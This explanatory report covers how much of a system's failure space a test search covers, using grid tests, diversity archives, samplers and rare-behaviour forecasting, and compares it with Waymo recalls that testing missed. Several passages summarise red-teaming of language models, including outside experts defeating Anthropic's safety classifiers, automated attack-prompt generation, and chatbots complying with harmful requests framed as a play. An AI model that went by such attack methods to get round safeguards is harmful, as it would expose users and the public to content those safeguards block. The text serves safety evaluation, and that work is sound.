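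Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests can lead to overfitting on a limited set of cases, and they recommend regular attacks by people. The results of those attacks also depend on who the attackers are. Nobody in the paid programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions from the third system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

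## Measurements of how much of the failure space a search covers

The outside experts' success shows that Anthropic's paid programme missed some failures, but not how many. Measuring coverage requires an independent record of the failures that exist. If the space is small enough, a tester can get that record by running every case.

### Running every case in a small space

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a 2021 literature review, notes that exhaustive search guarantees full coverage only if the space is discrete and reasonably small. For continuous quantities such as speed, the tester has to lay a grid over the space and run the system at each point.

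Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, tested an industrial valet-parking system on a full grid of simulated scenarios. In each one, a car drives itself to a parking space and a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle. The scenarios vary the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. With 25 values for each, the grid has 15,625 points. Running them all took about 43 hours, and 558 failed.

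The team then gave four search methods 2,000 runs each: random search; a genetic algorithm, which makes new tests by combining and altering the best earlier ones; the same algorithm with a bonus for variety; and a particle swarm, in which a group of tests moves towards the best positions found so far. They scored each search by measuring the distance from each of the 558 grid failures to the nearest failure the search had found, then averaging these distances. A lower score means better coverage.

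| Search method | Failures found in one search | Average distance, over ten searches |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 89 | 0.073 |
| Particle swarm | 57 | 0.106 |
| Genetic algorithm with variety bonus | 137 | 0.153 |
| Genetic algorithm | 429 | 0.231 |

The genetic algorithm found almost five times as many failures as random search, but it covered the failure space worst because the failures it found were close together. Combining the variety bonus with regular injections of random tests closed about half the gap in coverage.

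Sorokin and colleagues also give a geometric reason. Their searches optimise two scores, the distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at the closest point. The best trade-offs between two scores form a curve (the Pareto front), while the failures fill an area, so a search that converges on the curve leaves most of the area unexplored. The experiment is better evidence than this argument, because the table counts every failure found during the search, while the argument covers only where the search ends up.

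Random search did well partly because failures were common. Under the strictest of three definitions of failure, only 62 grid points (0.4%) failed, and the difference in coverage between random search and the plain genetic algorithm was no longer statistically significant. If a system fails once in 100,000 runs, 2,000 random runs will find no failures 98% of the time. The study is good evidence that the number of failures found is a poor guide to coverage, but it doesn't show that random search is practical for rare catastrophes.

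*TESTNAV* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this one, but it measures only how quickly a search recovers the Pareto front, meaning the best trade-offs between harm to performance and closeness to the original input. A method can do well on this measure and still be poor at finding failures elsewhere. The paper combines several kinds of damage to a system's input at various severities, which gives a finite list of tests. On these tests, a Pareto search scored 0.704, a greedy search 0.557 and random search 0.510.

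A grid can also miss failures. In the valet-parking grid, neighbouring start times are about 0.2 seconds apart, so a failure that needs more exact timing can fall between two points. Sorokin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't confirm that the grid touched every failure region. The score is also an average, so missing a small region barely changes it. If a search misses a region that holds ten of the 558 failures and lies 0.5 from its nearest find, its score worsens by less than 0.01. Each grid failure counts equally, however often a car would meet that situation, so the score measures coverage by volume rather than by probability or harm.

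The number of runs also rises quickly as more numbers are used to describe the scene. Using six instead of three would take 244 million runs, or about 77 years at the same speed. Combinatorial testing needs far fewer runs because it requires only that every pair of values (or every triple) occurs together in some test. Ten quantities with five values each have nearly ten million combinations, but a few dozen tests can include every pair. Those tests will catch any failure that two particular values always cause together, but can miss one that needs three.

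### Archives that reward variety

When nobody can list the true failures, testers often reward variety and report how much of it they got. The standard method is quality-diversity search, also called illumination search, which keeps the best case for each combination of chosen features. DeepHyperion, for instance, uses features that people can interpret to test deep-learning systems. For the racing car, such a search could go like this:

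1. Choose two features, say the sharpness of the tightest bend and the number of bends. Divide each into ten ranges, which gives an archive of 100 cells.
2. Run the car on some random tracks and put each track in the cell that matches its features. If two tracks land in the same cell, keep the one on which the car came closer to the wall.
3. Pick a filled cell at random and make a small change to its track.
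4. Run the car on the new track and work out which cell it belongs to.
5. Store the new track if that cell is empty or if the car came closer to the wall than on the track already there.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out, then collect the tracks that ended in a crash.

The search compares each track only with others in its own cell, so finding many crashes on hairpins doesn't displace a crash on a gentle bend. The tester can measure diversity by the share of cells filled, and success rate by the share of filled cells that contain a crash.

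Rainbow Teaming (Samvelyan et al., 2024) applies the same idea to prompts for language models. Its two features are the kind of harm and the style of attack. One language model changes the prompts, and another compares the answers that two prompts produce. Curiosity-driven red teaming (Hong et al., 2024) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning instead of keeping an archive. The model gets an extra reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones in wording or meaning. To compare meaning, the method uses a neural network's numerical summaries of the sentences.

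None of these scores identifies the causes of failures. If a chatbot complies with harmful requests whenever they are framed as a play, it will fail on fraud, weapons and self-harm alike, and that one fault will fill a whole column of the archive. The archive can also lose failures when different faults produce crashes with the same features. For example, if late braking causes one hairpin crash and a steering fault causes another, both may belong in the same cell, and the archive keeps only the closer one.

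*Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) tests software for robots whose tool must pivot about a fixed point, as in keyhole surgery. One testing strategy visited all 5,075 cells of a reference grid but still missed four of the failure patterns on the study's list, because different inputs in the same cell can fail in different ways. A high failure count was no more reliable as a measure of coverage, since it could come from observing one behaviour many times.

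Covering more kinds of situation may not find more faults. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), a generator designed to increase coverage reached more kinds of situation than the alternative in the same computing time. But as coverage rose from 38% to 68%, the share of test runs that found a fault hardly rose with it.

Which search looks more diverse can also depend on the choice of distance measure. Sorokin and colleagues cite two earlier comparisons of genetic and random search on driving systems. Humeniuk and colleagues measured how much the tests overlapped and found random search more diverse, while Ebadi and colleagues used the average straight-line distance between failing tests and found genetic search more diverse. Neither study compared its results with a reference set of actual failures, and the scores used with DeepHyperion don't use one either.

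Directed search is useful here because random search can leave hard-to-reach cells empty. *Searching for test data with feature diversity* (2017) compared ten ways of generating text strings, with length and number of digits as the features. Hill climbing, which keeps making small improvements, reached shorter strings with many digits that other methods had trouble producing. Failures in different cells may still come from the same fault. One way to check would be to repair a single fault and rerun the archive. If 60 of 100 failing cells then pass, those 60 probably had a common cause.

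### Sampling the whole failure distribution

A sampler that draws failures in proportion to their probability in deployment needs no features or variety bonus. The oldest approach is Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a known failure and proposes a small random change. If the changed case no longer fails, the sampler rejects it. If it still fails, the sampler moves to it whenever it is more likely in deployment than the current case, and half the time if it is half as likely. A long enough chain visits each failure in proportion to its probability.

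If failures form two separate regions, small changes seldom lead from one to the other across the safe region between them, so the proportion of each in the sample mostly reflects where the chains started. Delecki and colleagues add that versions of this method without access to the simulator's internals perform poorly on long sequences of disturbances. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) guides the steps with gradients, which indicate how each disturbance would change the outcome.

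That paper measures coverage on a grid over the space of disturbances. With n grid points a distance g apart, and d_j as the distance from point j to the nearest sampled case, the score is

C = 1 − (1/n) Σ min(d_j, g)/g

A grid point counts fully if a sampled case lies exactly on it and not at all if the nearest one is at least g away. The same set of failures therefore scores lower on a finer grid. Most grid points in a fairly safe system are not failures, so even a complete list of failures would score well below 1. The black-box validation survey describes another measure, star discrepancy, which compares the share of test cases in a box with the share of the space that the box occupies. It measures how evenly the test cases fill the whole space, not how well they cover the failures.

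Delecki and colleagues used a better measure of coverage for their diffusion sampler. For each of five problems, they ran ordinary random simulations until they had 1,000 true failures. Their simulated lunar lander misses its pad about once in 1.8 million landings, so that problem alone took two billion simulations, or 520 days of computing on a single processor core. They then drew a neighbourhood around each true failure, extending to the fifth-nearest other true failure, and counted the neighbourhoods that contained at least one of 1,000 generated cases. Because random simulation produces failures in proportion to their probability, this score reflects how much of the total failure probability the sampler covers.

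| Method | Lander: samples that fail | Lander: coverage | F-16: samples that fail | F-16: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 3% | 41% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | none | 42% | 34% |
| Diffusion sampler | 67% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

Adaptive stress testing had the highest success rate on the lander but covered almost none of the failure space, as expected of a method that looks for the single most likely failure. For a training set, the diffusion sampler's wider coverage outweighs its lower success rate.

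The F-16 score of 98% is about what a perfect sampler would get. A second batch of 1,000 true failures would score about 97% on average, because each neighbourhood has a 1 in 32 chance of containing none of them. But the test has little power to detect a missing failure mode. Leaving out a mode that causes 1% of failures would lower the score by about one percentage point, which is less than the variation between repeated trials on the lander. A mode that causes one failure in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the true sample, in which case the test cannot detect its omission.

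The problems had fairly simple sets of failures. The lander can drift off to the left or to the right, and Delecki and colleagues found no separate groups of disturbances for the F-16. The high score on the F-16 mostly reflects how well the sampler filled one region, and is weaker evidence that it can find scattered ones.

### Testing on another searcher's failures

Running two billion simulations is infeasible for most systems, but a second searcher can partly substitute for them. The tester trains a classifier on the first searcher's failures and measures how many of the second searcher's failures the classifier misses. The more common test holds out some of the first searcher's own failures, which can make the classifier look much better than it is.

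In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) searched for mistakes in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A text-to-image model generated images of a named object, so the prompt supplied the correct label. When a classifier misclassified an image, a captioning model described it, and the text-to-image model generated more images from that description. The search found, for example, that one classifier mistook flies for bees in 0.72% of fly images with a flower, compared with 0.0014% of fly images in general.

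Researchers collected 9,536 images that one classifier got wrong, then retrained it with 80% of them added to its ordinary training data. Its accuracy rose from 5.6% to 88.1% on the remaining 20% of those images, and fell from 82.6% to 82.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Part of that rise comes from how Wiles and colleagues chose the images. Every image had fooled the original network, and some of those mistakes were accidents of its training. A second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, got 23% of the images right under a looser standard that accepts any of its top three guesses. The held-out images also came from the same generator, pool of captions and selection rule as the training images. They don't mention keeping images with the same caption on one side of the split, so the training set may have included images very similar to the test images. The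 88.1% is decent evidence that the network learned what this search finds, but very little evidence about failures in general.

The two-region driving example shows how far apart the tests can be. Suppose the classifier trained on the narrow proposal passes every B track as safe:

| Crashes used for the test | Share the classifier misses |
|---|---|
| The same searcher's held-out crashes | under 0.1% |
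| Crashes from the best proposal for estimation | 47% |
| Crashes in real use | 67% |

Testing with a second searcher reveals the problem, but the rate it gives is still not the false negative rate in deployment. A fuller test would use several searchers with different methods and starting material, leave each one's findings out of training in turn, and keep near-duplicates on the same side of the split between training and test data. Anthropic's test on unfamiliar ways of disguising a request came closer to this design than the vision study did, but all its attacks sought answers to the same ten questions.

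Wiles and colleagues checked whether the failures carried over to images from other sources. They asked another generator, DALL·E 2, for 30 pictures of flies, and the classifier called none of them bees. When the prompt included a flower, it called nine of 30 flies bees. On photographs from an image search, adding a flower raised the count from zero to two of 30, so the weakness was not specific to the original generator. They could also have tested the retrained classifier on failures from other generators, which would have been more useful to anyone relying on the repair.

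Two searchers can miss the same failures. The vision search found that a green background makes the classifier more likely to mistake a Persian cat for a snow leopard, with an error rate of 0.0032%. When the researchers then tried cats in snow, the rate was five times as high. The search had missed this more serious failure, probably because the generator seldom puts a cat in snow unless prompted to. A second search built on the same generator could easily miss it too. Generators also produce some rare things too often. About 9% of the generated crayfish images contained a blue crayfish, while perhaps one crayfish in 10,000 is blue.

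### Estimating what a search has not found

The overlap between two searchers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many failure modes both missed. Suppose one finds 40 failure modes and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The second found 60% of the first one's modes. If it also found 60% of all modes, there are 50 in total, four of which neither searcher found. Ecologists count animals this way, and software engineers have used the same method with independent inspectors. But searchers that favour the same easy failures overlap more than independent ones would, so the estimate is too low.

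With only one searcher, a tester can use the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of failures. *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing by treating kinds of behaviour as species. Suppose a search has produced 500 failures of 40 kinds, and 12 of those kinds have appeared only once. The estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind is 12/500, or 2.4%, so the tester should expect to need about 42 more failures to see one.

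The number of groups seen exactly once in n draws (singletons), divided by n, estimates the chance that the next draw comes from an unseen group. If a group has probability p on each draw, the chance that n draws miss it and the next one hits it is p(1 − p)^n. The chance that it appears exactly once in n draws is np(1 − p)^(n−1), so it adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected value of the estimate. For a rare group, this contribution is only slightly larger than p(1 − p)^n. Summed over all groups, these differences make the estimate slightly too high on average.

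Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, therefore recommend this estimate as a conservative bound on the chance that a user encounters a defect that testing missed. It is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true probability in only 53% of samples. *STADS* cites a general limit of 1/n on the mean squared error, which for 500 failures allows a typical error of up to 4.5 percentage points, more than the estimate. The actual error is usually smaller, about one percentage point in this example if six groups appeared exactly twice.

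The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the failures. It is 100% if each of the 500 failures is its own group, since all of them are then singletons, and zero if "collision" is the only group. To estimate undiscovered causes, the tester therefore needs groups that correspond to causes, and diversity scores have the same problem.

The draws must also be independent and come from a fixed distribution. A genetic algorithm violates this requirement because it produces variants of failures it has already found. These variants turn singletons into groups of two or three, so the estimate falls even though the search has explored nothing new. Redwood's contractors would have had a similar effect when they reused a successful tactic.

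Even with perfect sorting and independent draws, the 2.4% applies only to this searcher's next failure. In the two-region example, only about one in 50,000 crashes from the narrow proposal is in B. A sample of 500 crashes will almost certainly include none from B, so the estimated chance that the next crash is in a new region will be zero. That estimate is very nearly right for this searcher, but two thirds of crashes on the road happen in B. The data would look the same if the searcher could not reach B at all.

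Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas make the same distinction between automated testing tools and people. A defect's frequency in a tool's output reflects how the tool generates inputs, while its frequency in user reports reflects how many people encounter it. Their bound requires user reports with one entry per encounter, which developers lack for catastrophes and don't want to collect.

Repairs change the estimate as well. The paper treats a defect that stops users from going further as hiding other defects. It claims that the estimate covers these hidden defects automatically, since no more users can reach them than reach the blocking defect. That works while the blocking defect remains. If 30% of users report one blocking defect and nobody reports anything else, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. Once the developers fix the defect, up to 30% of users may run into the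 defects it hid. An agent that learns to avoid hairpin crashes could reveal new failures in the same way, so the tester has to collect a fresh sample after each round of training.

### Extrapolating to rarer behaviour in language models

Good–Turing estimates use counts of failures that have already happened. With a language model, a tester can often get more information by estimating how close a query came to producing a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calls this the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the behaviour in question. This probability is tiny for most queries, and the danger in a large deployment comes from the few queries for which it is highest.

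The method measures how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries, and extends the trend using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It predicts a straight line when log(−log p), where p is that highest probability, is plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Suppose the highest probability is one in 100 million among 100 queries and one in 10,000 among 1,000 queries. The number of zeros has halved with ten times as many queries. If the trend continues, the highest probability would be about one in 100 among 10,000 queries and about one in ten among 100,000. A model could therefore look safe in a test with 1,000 queries even though the method forecasts a substantial risk at 100,000.

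The paper reports successful forecasts over as much as a thousandfold increase in queries. It can't check forecasts for billions of queries, but it argues that these only require extending the line somewhat further. This works only if the line stays straight and the test queries resemble future ones. The paper suggests taking test queries from past traffic or a small beta test, and updating the forecast as real queries arrive. The old queries won't include any new way of disguising requests that users discover later.

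In 2024, Wu and Hilton at ARC studied a narrower problem, in which the distribution of inputs is fully specified. They estimated how often language models would produce a specific, very rare next word. One family of methods used importance sampling to look for inputs that lead to the word. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated from it, without finding any input that leads to the word. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Importance sampling also produces positive examples, which are useful for training a classifier. But the models were small, and nobody can specify the distribution of real users' requests so exactly.

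*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* mentions direct optimisation as another way to find rare behaviour, and suggests weighing its assumptions against those of forecasting. Forecasting relies on the tail of the distribution keeping its shape, while optimisation relies on the search being able to reach the bad queries. If the forecast predicts many failures and the search finds none, the search is probably missing the queries that cause them.

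### Failures outside the parameters

All these measurements start from a description of the possible situations. The valet-parking grid varies only three numbers, so it leaves out wet floors, a second pedestrian and children too short for the sensor. Running all 15,625 tests can't reveal a failure that depends on any of these. If the testers added a parameter for whether the floor is dry or wet, the same tests would cover half of the new grid.

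The description also affects measurements of the failures it does include. The car's speed in that scenario runs from 0.3 to 3 metres per second. If a tester spaces the tests evenly by speed, about 37% of them are above 2 metres per second, but if the tester spaces them evenly by braking distance, about 56% are, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Switching from speed to braking distance would therefore change both the share of failures and the coverage score for the same car.

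Describing images in ordinary language restricts a search much less than describing them with three numbers, but it still restricts it. Wiles and colleagues point out that their method finds only failures that someone can put into words. In one of their images, the classifier mistook a crayfish for a chain-link fence. The reason was obvious from the picture, but the caption lacked the detail needed to recreate it. They also mention a photograph in ImageNet's training set of a lawnmower falling out of the sky. A generator prompted with "a realistic photograph of a lawnmower" might almost never produce such an image, so a tester would have to think of the scene and ask for it.

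## Failures of deployed systems that testing had missed

Deployed systems meet situations that nobody put in a test, so we can check the results of searches against their failures. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has a detailed public record of such failures. When it recalls its cars, it files a report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In the cases below, a recall meant a software update or a limit on where and when the cars may drive.

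In *Written Testimony* to a US Senate committee, Waymo's chief safety officer, Peña (2026), says that the company judges its software by twelve methods, each with its own acceptance criteria, and draws on simulation, closed-course tests and driving on real roads. Every software update must go through this review, and a board of three executives makes the final decision. By the time of the testimony, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The testimony doesn't list the simulated scenarios or explain how Waymo chooses them, so we can only infer whether its tests covered the conditions that led to a given failure.

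### Stopped school buses

US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on too early.

According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault arose when a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the feature could wrongly treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and move it off to clear the road.

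A stopped school bus is an obvious thing to test, so a simulator search could probably have found this failure. The search would have had to run on the new release, because the behaviour didn't appear in earlier ones. The simulated bus would also have had to stay long enough for the car to move off again, because a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a success.

Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and the first known event occurred on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. Waymo reports that it validated a fix and installed it between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritises staying stopped for a school bus over keeping out of other vehicles' way. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

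The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

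One of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives this preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the worker answered.

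This failure had the same outcome as the one in September, but it belongs to a different failure mode. Correcting the priority rule could not prevent it. A simulator search could not find it either if the simulator always answered the car's questions correctly. The searcher would need to control the remote worker's answers as well as the traffic, with a realistic model of how often people answer incorrectly.

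Waymo also collected new data in response to these incidents. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company said it had worked with the school district to record various light patterns and conditions, and was reviewing what it had learned. This is some evidence that incidents feed back into development, though Waymo didn't say in the statement whether the recordings became training examples or tests.

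### Closed freeway lanes

In 2026, Waymo cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. The first three rows below come from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and the last comes from Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Place | Cars | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April | Phoenix | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
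| 19 April | Phoenix | 5 | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| 5 November | San Francisco Bay Area | 3 | Entered an active construction zone |

Waymo says the cars in the May events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A fairly simple simulator could produce the second failure by placing a closed lane beside another hazard. The first failure depends on how cones and signs appear to the car's sensors, so a search cannot find it in a simulator that tells the planning software directly that a lane is closed.

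Waymo stopped freeway driving after the May events and began updating the software on 16 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. The company also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and let remote staff help more. It began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The next entry in the table came 133 days later. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, noting that the new incidents had followed corrective action. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere and filed another recall for closed lanes. It attributed the problem to unusual circumstances and was still working on a remedy, according to The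 Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Without a published cause for the new incidents, it's hard to tell whether the old failure mode persisted after the update or a new one appeared.

The table also shows how failures cluster in a fleet. Sixteen cars entered construction zones on only four dates. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake at the same closure, so these events are probably closer to four independent observations than to sixteen. The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume independent draws, so a tester who counted every car separately would be too confident in the results.

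### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

The danger detector worked here, but the car responded wrongly. The same is true of the September bus failure, in which the car had already yielded to the bus. More pictures of floods or school buses would have done little to prevent either failure. A classifier could have helped if it evaluated the planned action together with the scene, but its training set would then need examples of cars detecting a danger and doing the wrong thing. A search aimed only at the detector's mistakes does not produce such examples.

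As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May. These restrictions reduce the danger but don't improve the software's ability to handle floods, and they depend on predicting where the water will be. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

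### How these failures compare with searched ones

The simulator searches for driving failures mostly varied how pedestrians and other vehicles moved and how noisy the car's sensors were. Those changes would not reproduce a conflict between two driving rules, an unrecognised closure or a wrong answer from a remote worker. The closest match comes from aviation, where adaptive stress testing found aircraft receiving conflicting messages from their collision-avoidance systems. A search can therefore find conflicts between rules if the simulator contains the real decision software and situations where two of its rules require different actions.

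Another Waymo incident looks much more like a standard test. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California (NHTSA, 2026). Waymo reported minor injuries. The valet-parking study also uses a scenario in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, so testers do look for this kind of danger. The crash alone doesn't show whether better software could have prevented it.

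These cases are too few to estimate what share of road failures a search could have found. They do show that failures can depend on important factors outside the traffic scene, such as a software update or the staff who assist the car.

Safety classifiers for language models offer a useful comparison because the people who attack them can type anything. Outside experts defeated the third of Anthropic's classifier systems with text that Anthropic's paid attackers could also have written, but had not found with the methods and effort they used. Testing therefore missed this failure because the search was incomplete, not because the search space excluded it.

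Anthropic changed what its classifier could read, and Waymo dealt with the first school-bus fault by changing a priority. In both cases, the failure was useful mainly because engineers learned from it which part of the design to change. Adding it to a training set would have been a less direct remedy.

### Why incident records mislead

Recall files don't include failures that testing prevented. Suppose one company's software starts with 100 failure modes and a search lets engineers fix 90 of them, while another company's software starts with ten and the company never searches. Each has ten left that could appear on the road. At the first company, those ten will look unlike the failures the search found, because engineers have already fixed those. Someone who compared the remaining failures with the ones the search found might conclude that the search was looking for the wrong failures, even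 though it led to the removal of 90 of the original 100.

Someone also has to notice the failures that do happen. When NHTSA (2025) opened its school-bus investigation, its summary listed one incident, taken from a media report about a car in Atlanta, and no reports from the manufacturer. Austin's count is large partly because its school buses have cameras, which recorded various infractions by Waymo cars, according to Education Week (2026). A district without such cameras could have as many violations and report none. Waymo's own monitoring found the first known school-bus event and can catch events that no outsider sees, but outsiders learn of these only when the company reports them.

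Companies also disclose little about their testing. Waymo left the space for the defect's cause empty on NHTSA's recall form in all three of the reports discussed here, though its descriptions of the defects partly make up for this. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for every test and simulation related to the school-bus behaviour. NHTSA made a similar request about the Santa Monica collision, but the answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply, apparently because it was redacted. The regulator may therefore know whether Waymo had simulated a child running out from behind a parked car, but independent researchers cannot check.

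The hardest number to obtain is exposure, or how often the cars met the situation in which they could fail. Peña reports ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places. Distance is a reasonable denominator for crashes in general, but a fleet can drive millions of miles at night without meeting a school bus. NHTSA therefore asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

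Without that count, comparing violation totals with human drivers' also doesn't show who is more likely to pass any particular bus. Austin recorded thousands of stop-arm violations during the school year, and School Bus Fleet reports that officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, but there are also far more human drivers.

The same gap makes it hard to judge Waymo's eight months without a citation. Those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation doesn't always lead to a citation. If the cars encountered 3,000 stopped buses in that time and passed none illegally, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. With 30,000 encounters, the limit would be one in 10,000.
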